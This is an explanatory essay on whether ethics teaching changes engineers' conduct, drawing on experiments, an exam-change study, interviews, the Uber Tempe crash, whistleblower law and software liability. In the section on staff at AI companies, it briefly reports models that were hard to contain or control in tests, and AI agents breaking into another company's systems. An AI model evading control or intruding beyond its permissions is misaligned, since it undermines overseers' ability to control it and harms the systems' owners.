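About 400 machine learning engineers each developed an algorithm to predict people's maths test scores from the biographical details on a job application. Around 80% were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. These participants averaged 1.2 years' work experience, although 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged nearly four years' experience.

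The engineers used their algorithms to predict scores for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also tested the algorithms on candidates who were identical except for their gender, so any difference in their predicted scores had to be caused by gender.

The groups differed in their training data (the examples from which an algorithm learns) and in the advice they received. The biased data had a realistic flaw. In the trial's registration, also called *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) explain that the people in the sample fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, which biased the data against women.

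| What the engineers received | Result |
|---|---|
| Biased data | The benchmark for the other groups |
| Data without the flaw | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because of lower variance and not lower bias |
| Biased data, the reminder and a short technical paper | Less bias from engineers who understood the paper, but most did not follow it and did worse than engineers with only the reminder |

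Understanding the reminder's result requires distinguishing bias from variance. Bias is error that leans in one direction, such as predicting scores that are too low for women on average. Variance is scatter, which makes some predictions too high and others too low. Inaccuracy is often measured by the average squared error, which equals the bias squared plus the variance, leaving aside what no algorithm could predict. Suppose an algorithm underrates women by 6 points on average and its predictions have a standard deviation of 8, so the squared error is 36 + 64 = 100. Reducing the standard deviation to 6 lowers the error to 72, but the algorithm still underrates women by 6 points on average. The reminder seems to have worked in roughly this way, perhaps because it made engineers more careful without helping them correct the flaw in the data.

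The technical paper did explain, without jargon, how to correct for a skewed sample, for instance by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are missing from it. The engineers who understood the paper reduced bias, but understanding can't be assigned at random, and they may have been better programmers who would have produced less biased algorithms anyway. A fair comparison includes everyone who received the paper, whether or not they understood it, and as a group they did no better than those who received only the reminder.

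Cowgill and Dell'Acqua warned of this before the trial ended, writing that programmers might misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or apply them wrongly. A course could do better than a handout because a teacher can set exercises and correct mistakes. The Harvard module gave students that kind of practice by having them design a hiring algorithm with less disparate impact, while a module that only raises awareness is closer to the reminder. The experiment therefore supports teaching the technique thoroughly if it is taught at all.

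Better data reduced bias more than either kind of advice did. About a third of the reduction came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with better data put in more effort and responded more strongly to rewards. But engineers often have to work with the data they are given, and collecting more representative data costs money that a manager has to approve. The four-page summary of the trial does not give the size of these effects, so it is hard to judge how much bias remained with better data.

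The task also rewarded correcting bias more than many jobs do. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua based the students' grades and the freelancers' prizes and bonuses on accuracy for a representative population, so an engineer who corrected the bias could expect to do better. An employer who cares mostly about the launch date, or who tests a product on the same skewed data, gives engineers much less reason to make the correction.

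The engineers also took a test of implicit bias about gender and careers. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that those with low scores wrote less biased code, or that women or members of minorities did. A course might therefore change students' attitudes to gender without changing their algorithms, so studies that measure only attitudes may not show whether a course affects conduct.

### A class that changed what students bought

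Neither of these experiments tested a class. The clearest controlled evidence that ordinary teaching can change everyday behaviour comes from teaching about the ethics of eating meat. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could watch a video that included footage of factory farms. The other group did the same for an article about giving to charity.

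Two of the three researchers, Cokelet and Singer, predicted beforehand that students would buy less meat. The third, Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable difference, partly because earlier research had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but reported eating about as much of it.

The result went against Schwitzgebel's expectation. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought on campus with their student cards, and focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most drinks and small snacks. In the meat group, the share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards. In the charity group, it was 52% both times. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have cut down on meat a little, and the researchers saw no sign that the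 effect faded over the several weeks they could observe.

The students didn't know that anyone would look at their receipts, so they had no reason to change what they bought to impress the researchers. In the spring, the researchers filled pairs of discussion groups almost at random, but they could not do so in the autumn. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who taught the meat classes were vegetarians. They also varied in how persuasive they were, with agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranging from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's. The statistical analysis of purchases allowed for differences between students but not between assistants, so it probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

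The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant and recorded what they bought. Only a third of the students used them, and 10% in each group chose a vegetarian or vegan meal. With so few vouchers used, the test could have missed an effect of several percentage points, so this result neither contradicts nor confirms the receipts.

The questionnaires help in judging other research on ethics teaching because they show that an end-of-course survey can detect a change in opinions and still be a poor guide to which students changed their behaviour. After the class, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29% of the charity group. But individual students' opinions were only weakly related to what they bought (the correlation was −0.13) and accounted for less than 2% of the variation in meat buying. Even agreement with the statement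 "I plan to choose non-factory farmed or vegetarian foods when they are available" accounted for only about 5%.

Not every lesson had the intended effect. Students who had read Singer's argument against spending money on luxuries were slightly less inclined to say they would avoid luxuries than students who had studied the ethics of eating meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have reacted against a challenge to their way of life, or may have realised how much they would have to give up.

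In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, all 730 students read and discussed the article about meat, and half also watched the video. According to a summary by Faunalytics, an animal advocacy research organisation, about a third of those who answered a second questionnaire said they would avoid factory-farmed meat. But 32% of this group's larger purchases still contained meat, compared with 47% for students who made no such commitment and 53% for students outside the class. These numbers fit the original finding but are weaker evidence for it, because students who take philosophy may already eat differently from other students.

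A student can easily switch to the vegetarian dish at lunch, and gets another chance the next day. An engineer who objects to a design usually has to ask a manager, delay a release or annoy a colleague.

### An exam for financial advisers

The evidence closest to showing a lasting effect on professionals comes from finance. In the United States, people who already sell financial products often take the Series 66 exam to qualify as investment advisers, typically after about five years in the industry. Until the end of 2009, 80% of the questions covered rules and ethics and 20% covered technical material, but from January 2010 the split was 50–50. NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, designs the exam. Its new outline, *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011), includes topics such as financial ratios and types of investment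 risk.

Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used a change to an exam for financial advisers as a natural experiment. They found that advisers who had passed the older exam, which had more material on rules and ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. The data covered nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers from 2007 to 2017 (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught*).

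The change was probably larger than it sounds. *Yes, ethics can be taught* (Beasley, 2019) cites a guide that recommends 75 to 100 hours of preparation. If candidates divided their time in proportion to the questions, those who took the older exam spent about 22 to 30 more hours on rules and ethics than those who took the newer one. By comparison, many embedded ethics modules in computing take up one or two classes and a homework assignment.

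Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers who had the same employer in the same location and year. Simply comparing everyone who passed before 2010 with everyone who passed afterwards would be misleading, because the earlier group might have worked at different firms, or in places with more elderly clients, who are easier to cheat. Complaints might also have surged after the financial crisis. But two advisers at one branch in 2014, one of whom passed in 2008 and the other in 2011, work under the same local management and in the same market, so these factors can't explain a difference in their conduct.

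However, the adviser who passed first has held the qualification for longer, and experience may affect conduct. The researchers adjusted for experience. They could do this because people take the exam at different points in their careers, so two advisers with ten years in the industry each may have sat different versions. But one of them qualified earlier in their career than the other, and ambitious or careful people might be more likely to qualify early.

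Selection might also explain the result. A more technical exam might attract or pass a different sort of person, which would make the older exam look better even if it taught nobody anything. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that selection is not the whole explanation, and two facts make their conclusion more plausible. First, NASAA changed the exam because people wanted more technical training, which gives no obvious reason for candidates' honesty to change at the same time. Second, Walsh reports in *Can ethics be taught?*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the version of the exam often made no difference at firms where misconduct was common. If the older exam had simply let in more honest people, one would expect them to behave better at those firms too, unless the firms had corrupted them.

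One-fourth is a relative figure, and the absolute difference depends on how common misconduct is. Sutherland reports that about 8% of financial representatives and advisers have misconduct of any kind on their records. That share builds up over whole careers, so the proportion who commit misconduct in a single year must be lower, and probably much lower. Suppose the annual rate is 8 in 1,000 among advisers who took the newer exam. The rate among those who took the older one would then be 6 in 1,000, a difference of 2 per 1,000 each year. If the true rate is half as high, the difference is 1 per 1,000. A change of this size would be worthwhile across a large profession, but a single firm would struggle to notice it.

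The researchers count only recorded misconduct, so advisers who had studied the rules on record-keeping more thoroughly might have been better at avoiding complaints or hiding what they did. But Beasley reports that they were also less likely to commit theft and forgery, which the exam did not directly address. Knowing more rules is a poor explanation for that difference, since advisers already know that forging a client's signature is wrong. In a statement from MIT Sloan, Sutherland suggests that training made advisers value their reputations more and made misconduct psychologically harder. Reputation is partly a matter of incentives, since an adviser with a bad record may lose clients or a job.

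The least experienced advisers responded most to the older exam, while those who already had misconduct on their records responded little or not at all. Among the advisers who benefited, the effect was still visible years later. This fits the idea that early teaching forms habits. The Toronto results fit it less well, because students' confidence fell between terms. But the two studies measured different things, and better conduct might last even if confidence fades.

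Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave firms involved in scandals. In 2016, news broke that the bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets. Sutherland reports that, of the bank's advisers, those who had passed the older exam were the most likely to leave afterwards. Walsh reports that, across the industry, advisers who had passed it were 6.5% more likely to leave firms that later had a major scandal. They may have seen warning signs, such as aggressive sales practices, before the public did.

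The advisers who left did what Vardi wishes more of Uber's employees had done, but it isn't clear that clients benefited. An adviser who leaves stops taking part in the misconduct, and a wave of departures might alert a regulator. Departures also leave the firm with fewer people who object. Beasley quotes the researchers' worry that this creates a "vicious cycle".

### From advisers to engineers

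Investment advisers must pass an exam before giving advice, whereas most software engineers need no licence. Advisers also owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the client's interests ahead of their own. The ethics questions in the Series 66 exam cover that duty, so candidates learn what the law already requires of them. An engineer who studies the ethics of recommendation algorithms may start work at a company that has no comparable duty to users.

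Clients can look up an adviser's past misconduct in BrokerCheck, a public database, but there is usually no such record when an engineer designs a misleading consent screen. If the older exam worked partly by making advisers care more about their reputations, the same teaching would probably affect software engineers less. The lack of records is also one reason nobody has been able to run the same study on engineers.

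These differences make it hard to conclude from the result that teaching works better than law. The older exam covered rules as well as ethics, and regulators could punish advisers who broke those rules. Some of the exam's effect may have come from making advisers more aware of the law, and the result doesn't show how the same lessons would have worked on people who faced no such penalties.

An adviser can decide alone whether to forge a signature, so the finding probably applies best to things an engineer can do without anyone's approval, such as looking up a former partner's data or copying an employer's code. It is much less informative about decisions that a whole team makes and a manager approves. If ethics training had little effect on advisers at firms where misconduct was common, it may also have little effect on engineers at companies that reward harmful designs.

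## What stops an engineer who sees a problem from acting?

An engineer who spots a harmful design can rarely change it alone. Other people set the deadline, pay for extra work and decide when to release the product, so the engineer has to persuade them, work around them or leave.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers what happens after they see a problem. In the summer of 2022 they surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited through Twitter, programming message boards, the Stack Overflow blog and a developer meetup, and let participants decide what counted as an ethical concern. Respondents had been coding for 17 years on average. Most interviewees were contractors, worked for companies that sell to other businesses, or worked for non-technology companies.

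Respondents worried most often about military use (17 respondents), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). One worried about storing what people typed into a sign-up form before they submitted it. Another wrote about pushing shoppers to buy by falsely telling them that stock was almost gone.

Concerns were harder to resolve when they called more of the employer's plans into question.

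| What the engineer objected to | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding GPS coordinates in a way that would deny some people insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened dismissal, and the engineer quit |
| A product | Telecoms software that the engineer suspected was for government surveillance | The engineer did as little work as possible and found another job |
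| The business itself | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in objecting |

The engineer who worried about the cranes had good timing, because a series of well-known accidents had already made everybody nervous about the simulations. The one working on insurance had a reasonable fix, adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary, but the client said she did not care. In another case, a manager agreed that an app shouldn't track employees outside working hours, but rejected a proposal to switch off tracking whenever they left the site, because it was too much work.

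Some engineers succeeded by not mentioning ethics much. A researcher who feared that a face recognition project would help surveillance argued that the team was too small to identify people in pictures, and persuaded it to work on checking whether two pictures showed the same person. Others refused outright. One engineer thought a rushed update to hospital software could endanger patients and told a manager to write them up or fire them, and management reconsidered. Several quietly did bad work on purpose, including one who wrote a poor tool for getting past spam filters.

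Quitting or refusing work had mixed results. After quitting, one contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project. Another respondent turned down a contract, but the company hired somebody else. That respondent thought it might have been more ethical to take the job and do it badly.

Widder and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is lack of power rather than failure to spot the problem. Their interviews are good evidence that lack of power stops some people, but not of how common this is, because people with a story to tell were more likely to respond and the accounts rely on memory. The study also left out engineers who never noticed a problem, so it provides little evidence of how often failure to notice is the obstacle. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene but often did not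 realise how many ethical decisions they were making. A course that teaches people to notice such decisions could still help those developers.

### Somebody else's module

Large software systems consist of modules, self-contained parts that programmers can build and repair without knowing the details of the rest. This makes big projects manageable, but it also means that an engineer may have little contact with the people who will use the software or be harmed by it.

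Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that dealing with it was a job for someone earlier or later in the supply chain. In one of the paper's examples, a camera system that detects intruders at a power plant might start as academic research, become a free pre-trained model, and then pass to a contractor who adapts it to the plant's equipment.

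A researcher near the start of the development chain compared the work to making equipment that makes pipes, which somebody else then turns into gun barrels. An engineer who assembled a translation demo from existing parts did not take full responsibility for them, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client had the final responsibility. Further along, the technical lead at a company selling virtual reality software to the defence industry was glad that programme managers kept the engineers away from customers. Each position is understandable, since nobody can foresee every use of a general tool, but together they can leave nobody responsible for a problem. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

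The division of labour matters less when engineers see the people affected. One of the few exceptions in the interviews was an engineer whose team had to build a system for tracking garment workers. In the client's training videos she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and she realised the algorithm would report them for taking a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only one who watched the videos.

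Laws can also make someone responsible for addressing a concern. Nearly half of the interviewees mentioned privacy laws or similar rules in their company or industry. These rules gave them a shared vocabulary and a process to follow. Concerns not covered by such rules were easier to drop. One engineer doing military research wanted more discussion of statistical bias in weapons but was less troubled by whom the customer chose to target.

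This is a problem for ethics modules that only teach students to recognize possible harms. A student can learn to list everyone a design might hurt, do it well at work, and still conclude that another team should handle the problem. But the interviews do not measure how often that conclusion leads to harm, and 26 of the 27 interviewees were men.

### Who pays for an objection

An engineer who objects often stands to lose more than they gain. The defect described earlier would cost $100,000 to remove and cause $200,000 in expected harm if left alone. If raising it carries a 5% risk of losing a job, and finding another would mean $80,000 in lost pay, the engineer who raises it bears an expected cost of $4,000 and gets only a clear conscience in return. Strangers get the benefit, and if the defect does hurt someone, the company usually pays any damages.

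Liability can indirectly help engineers act. A company that expects to pay for the harm a defect causes has a reason to reward the engineer who finds it, or at least not to punish them. But liability could also make some managers prefer not to receive warnings in writing, because a written warning may later be evidence in court that the company knew about the defect.

Acting on a concern is much harder for some engineers than for others. Widder and colleagues' respondents found it easier if they had savings, no children or, in one case, money from a father's life insurance. Immigrants on US H-1B work visas have a short time to find another employer before they must leave the country. One interviewee who worked on software for aid organisations raised a concern, and a director told them their career in the sector was more or less over. Other consequences included depression and feeling like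 an outcast. A friendly boss could also make objecting harder, and one person found it easier to challenge a manager they knew only through remote work.

Even people employed to work on ethics can lose their jobs. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) reports that Google fired Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics, while she was trying to publish a paper on the risks of large language models (Google called it a resignation). Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams and said it had moved the work into product teams.

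Surveys give conflicting impressions of how many engineers would refuse questionable work. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. About 74% said they would build a feature that restricts certain freedoms, for example by putting citizens under surveillance, and over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet in a 2021 survey in Swiss Made Software's *ethics & technology trends*, 63% said they would refuse morally questionable work. The wording may explain most of the difference. "Morally questionable" prompts people to imagine something they already condemn, while a security feature comes with a justification. In the Swiss survey, 53% would raise concerns inside the company but only 7% in public, as one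 would expect if going public is riskier for them.

Job applicants face the same trade-off, and the students Abdalla and colleagues surveyed put pay first and ethics last.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, had warned the self-driving unit's top executives that the software was dangerous and that many of the back-up drivers lacked proper training. Efrati first reported the warning in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*.

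Miller's 890-word email went to the head of the unit, other executives and lawyers, according to Corbett's *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (2018). He wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February and that the cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles" (Fortune, 2018). *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (Leftlane News, 2018) reports that he proposed putting a second person back in each car. He had already asked for an investigation of a near-crash in November 2017 and was told that such incidents "happen all of the time", according to the technology site Packt Hub.

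The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, later found much to support him. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking and relied on the operator to react in an emergency. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash.

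The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with the way people stop paying attention to automated systems, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but seldom checked the footage, even though its checks over about ten months caught 18 people breaking the phone policy.

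Stopping the tests would have prevented the crash, but it isn't certain that Miller's second operator would have saved Herzberg. Under the old arrangement, that person recorded events on a laptop and might not have been watching the road either. But they would have been sitting next to a colleague who kept looking at a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

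Miller's count of accidents is also hard to reconcile with the official one. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month. Most were minor. Miller may have included damage that occurred while people were driving. By either count, Uber had enough warning to investigate.

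Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Fortune (2019) reports that in March 2019 the prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors then charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). No executive or engineer faced charges. Miller had left Uber the month of the crash, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), but that alone does not show that anyone forced him to leave.

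In terms of Rest's model, Miller did everything ethics teaching aims for. He noticed the problem, judged it serious, cared enough to act and wrote to the people who could fix it. More ethics teaching could hardly have helped him. It might have helped the people who read his email, but they also had a reason to keep the cars on the road.

### What makes objecting easier

Before the crash, Uber had a system that encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules. This could help catch an operator using a phone, but it was no use for challenging the decision to put one operator in each car. After the crash, Uber introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee ask for testing to be suspended. It also brought back the second operator and separated its safety staff from the development team. By the time testing resumed in December 2018, the software could anticipate jaywalkers,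 and Uber's own simulation showed a newer version braking in time to avoid hitting Herzberg. So the engineers were able to make the car much safer once managers wanted them to. By then there had been a death, a state ban and a federal investigation, and there is no way to tell which of them mattered most.

A right to ask for a suspension is weaker than a right to order one. According to Packt Hub, Miller had wanted all staff to have the right to order one. But one person's mistaken alarm could then stop everybody's work.

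Engineers have more influence when they act together, because a company can replace one person more easily than hundreds. The best-known example is Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest changed what Google did, which makes it stronger evidence than most surveys in this field. But Project Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

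When a company refuses work, a competitor can take it on, just as a new recruit can do what an engineer refuses to do. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a dispute over safety between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. The department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

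Few of the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study had considered collective action. One had tried to organise a union, alone.

A good outside offer also makes objecting less risky. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) argues that technology workers have power because their skills are scarce, and one of Widder and colleagues' interviewees remembered that every developer they knew still had work after the 2008 financial crash. The job market looks less secure now. Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew that people are afraid they might not find another job. High pay makes leaving easier by letting people build up savings, but it also gives them more to lose.

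### Protection for whistleblowers

The law can make speaking up less risky by forbidding employers to retaliate. California already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. But this protection doesn't help engineers much, because many of the designs that trouble them are legal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further for a small group of employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most powerful AI models. It protects them when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give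 anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which means roughly a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law would not protect the engineer who objected to the insurance software, or someone in Miller's position warning about a car that might kill one pedestrian.

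The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover more people. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors throughout the AI industry who report a violation of federal law, a security vulnerability, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It has no 50-casualty threshold, but it would not protect engineers whose software does not involve AI.

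Even with a broad right to sue, an employee can only be compensated by a court after the employer has retaliated and the employee has sued. A worker on an H-1B visa may have to leave the country long before the case ends. The anonymous channel in SB 53 may therefore be more useful to many people than the right to sue, provided that colleagues can't guess who sent the report.

### Staff at the AI companies

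Engineers at the leading AI companies ought to be in a better position to act than most, because they have scarce skills and their employers say publicly that the technology is dangerous. Many of them still worry that their concerns won't prevail.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were very hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff who understand the risks told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

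OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Anonymous sources do not reveal what share of staff agree with them, and the most worried people may be the most likely to talk to a reporter. But some researchers have expressed similar views under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. Fortune (2026) quotes another researcher, Marks,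 who said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

So some people at these companies, including senior ones, do recognise the problem. The companies face the individual engineer's problem on a larger scale. A company that holds back loses revenue and influence, while everybody shares the benefit, and a competitor may go ahead anyway. Events may also have influenced the companies more than employees' objections did. A source told Axios that thinking at the AI labs began to shift after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

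### What teaching could add

Advocates of teaching can accept most of this and reply that courses should prepare students for it, as Widder and colleagues themselves argue. In one review of syllabuses they cite, fewer than a quarter of the courses covered the systems of power, such as business models and pricing, within which engineers have to get problems fixed. They want students to learn how to present a concern in terms that matter to the employer, find allies, and choose an employer whose work they can support.

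The interviews suggest that these skills sometimes work. The face recognition researcher got a project changed by talking about staffing, and another interviewee used the company directory to find colleagues with similar concerns and start discussion groups. But these are stories from people who already had the skills, and nobody tested whether a course could teach those skills to others.

The second part of the reply is that teaching also changes the colleagues of the person who objects. Cech and Finelli's *Training Watchdog Engineers* reports a pilot survey in which half of employed US engineers agreed that raising concerns about diversity undermines an engineer's credibility. If most engineers had learned that raising concerns is part of the job, anyone who raised one would have less to fear from their team. A study that follows only individual students would miss this benefit. But it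 depends on a large share of the profession taking such courses, and less than a quarter of the engineers in the pilot had received training in their responsibilities for public welfare as part of their engineering education.

The surveys link remembered ethics training to acting on concerns and to less fear of losing colleagues' respect. This gives this reply some indirect support, although the surveys cannot rule out self-selection. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) provides a measure of whether people feel able to voice their views on ethical practices. However, people who feel able to speak may not do so, and Miller's email shows that those who do may not be heeded.

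The financial advisers who had studied more ethics for their exam were somewhat more likely to leave their firms before a scandal, so training may make people more willing to leave a bad employer without making them better at changing it. Courses might do more good through students who become managers and receive warnings from staff, but no study in this literature has followed students into management.

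## Who is legally responsible when software causes harm?

A manager has more reason to act on an engineer's warning if ignoring it could cost the company money. The company's liability depends on the kind of harm and on where the victim lives. American courts apply rules they developed for physical goods and for professions such as medicine, and these often fit software badly. The European Union has rewritten its rules so that software counts as a product from 9 December 2026. Both systems help someone with a physical injury much more than someone who has lost money, privacy or a fair chance at a job.

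### Contracts and financial loss in the United States

Most commercial software comes with a licence that customers must accept before using it. The licence usually provides the software "as is", with no promise that it will work properly, and limits damages to roughly what the customer paid. American courts often enforce such terms, especially between businesses. In M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software (2000), a bug in a bidding program led a construction company to bid about $1.95 million too little for a project. Timberline had already given a corrected version to some customers who had run into the bug. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited damages to the licence fee.

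The economic loss rule usually prevents a customer who has lost only money from getting around the licence by suing for negligence. Courts reason that businesses can bargain over financial risks in their contracts, and that financial losses can spread almost without limit. If a payment system fails for a day, thousands of shops lose sales, and their suppliers and staff may lose income. States recognise different exceptions to the rule. In May 2025, for example, a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines go ahead with a gross negligence claim against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. Delta put its losses at about $500 million.

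These rules can remove most of the incentive to fix a defect. In the earlier example, a company could spend $100,000 to remove a one-in-five chance of doing $1 million of harm. Suppose the harm would consist of lost sales at 100 businesses, each of which paid $500 for the software under a licence that limits damages to the price. The company would then owe at most $50,000, so its expected liability would fall from $200,000 to $10,000, well below the cost of the repair. It might still fix the defect to keep its customers.

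Licences offer much less protection when somebody gets hurt. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, courts presume that limiting damages for physical injury from consumer goods is unconscionable. A licence also generally binds only the people who accept it, so it would not stop a claim by a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

### Why programmers rarely face malpractice claims

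Doctors and lawyers can face claims for malpractice, a form of negligence in which the court compares their work with that of a competent member of their profession. Many states also let clients sue professionals for purely financial loss, so software customers have tried to sue programmers for malpractice.

Courts have mostly refused to let people sue programmers for professional malpractice. In Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register (1979), a federal court in New Jersey declined to create a new tort of "computer malpractice", reasoning that the technical complexity of work and its importance to business did not by themselves justify greater liability. Other judges have pointed out that states do not license programmers as they license doctors. An Indiana appeals court disagreed in 1986, comparing hiring a programmer to consulting a lawyer or doctor, but few courts have followed it.

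Programmers and their employers can be liable for ordinary negligence. It is hard to show what reasonable care required, because competent programmers disagree about how much testing is enough. Licensing might have produced clearer standards, but hardly anyone sought a licence. The United States introduced a professional engineering exam in software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

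Recognising programming as a profession could also make ethics teaching more relevant in court. Lawyers could then cite the ACM's code of ethics as evidence of what a competent programmer does. At present, ignoring the code does not usually breach a legal duty.

### The dispute over whether software is a product

Strict product liability would spare victims from proving carelessness, but it applies only to products. The American Law Institute's Restatement of product liability law, a summary that many judges consult, defines a product as tangible personal property but lets courts include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Software inside a car or a pump is fairly easy to classify, because a court can treat the whole machine as the product. Software that people download or use online is harder, since some of it works like a tool and some is more like a book.

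Two people who relied on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms became so ill that they needed liver transplants. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher because it did not consider the ideas in a book to be a product. The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product.

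Judges have since reached different conclusions about different software. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey used to help decide whom to release before trial was not a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only for defects in the app's design and not for the ideas its chatbots expressed. This distinction seems sensible, although a chatbot's design can be difficult to separate from what it tells people. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would class AI systems as products.

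Online services have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996). It stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a website is normally not liable for a user's defamatory post. Companies have also used it to defend against claims that their products were badly designed. In Herrick v. Grindr (2019), a man's former boyfriend had created fake dating profiles that sent a stream of strangers to his home and workplace. The man argued that the app was defective because it lacked basic safety features. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred this claim, because the harm came from what the former boyfriend had posted.

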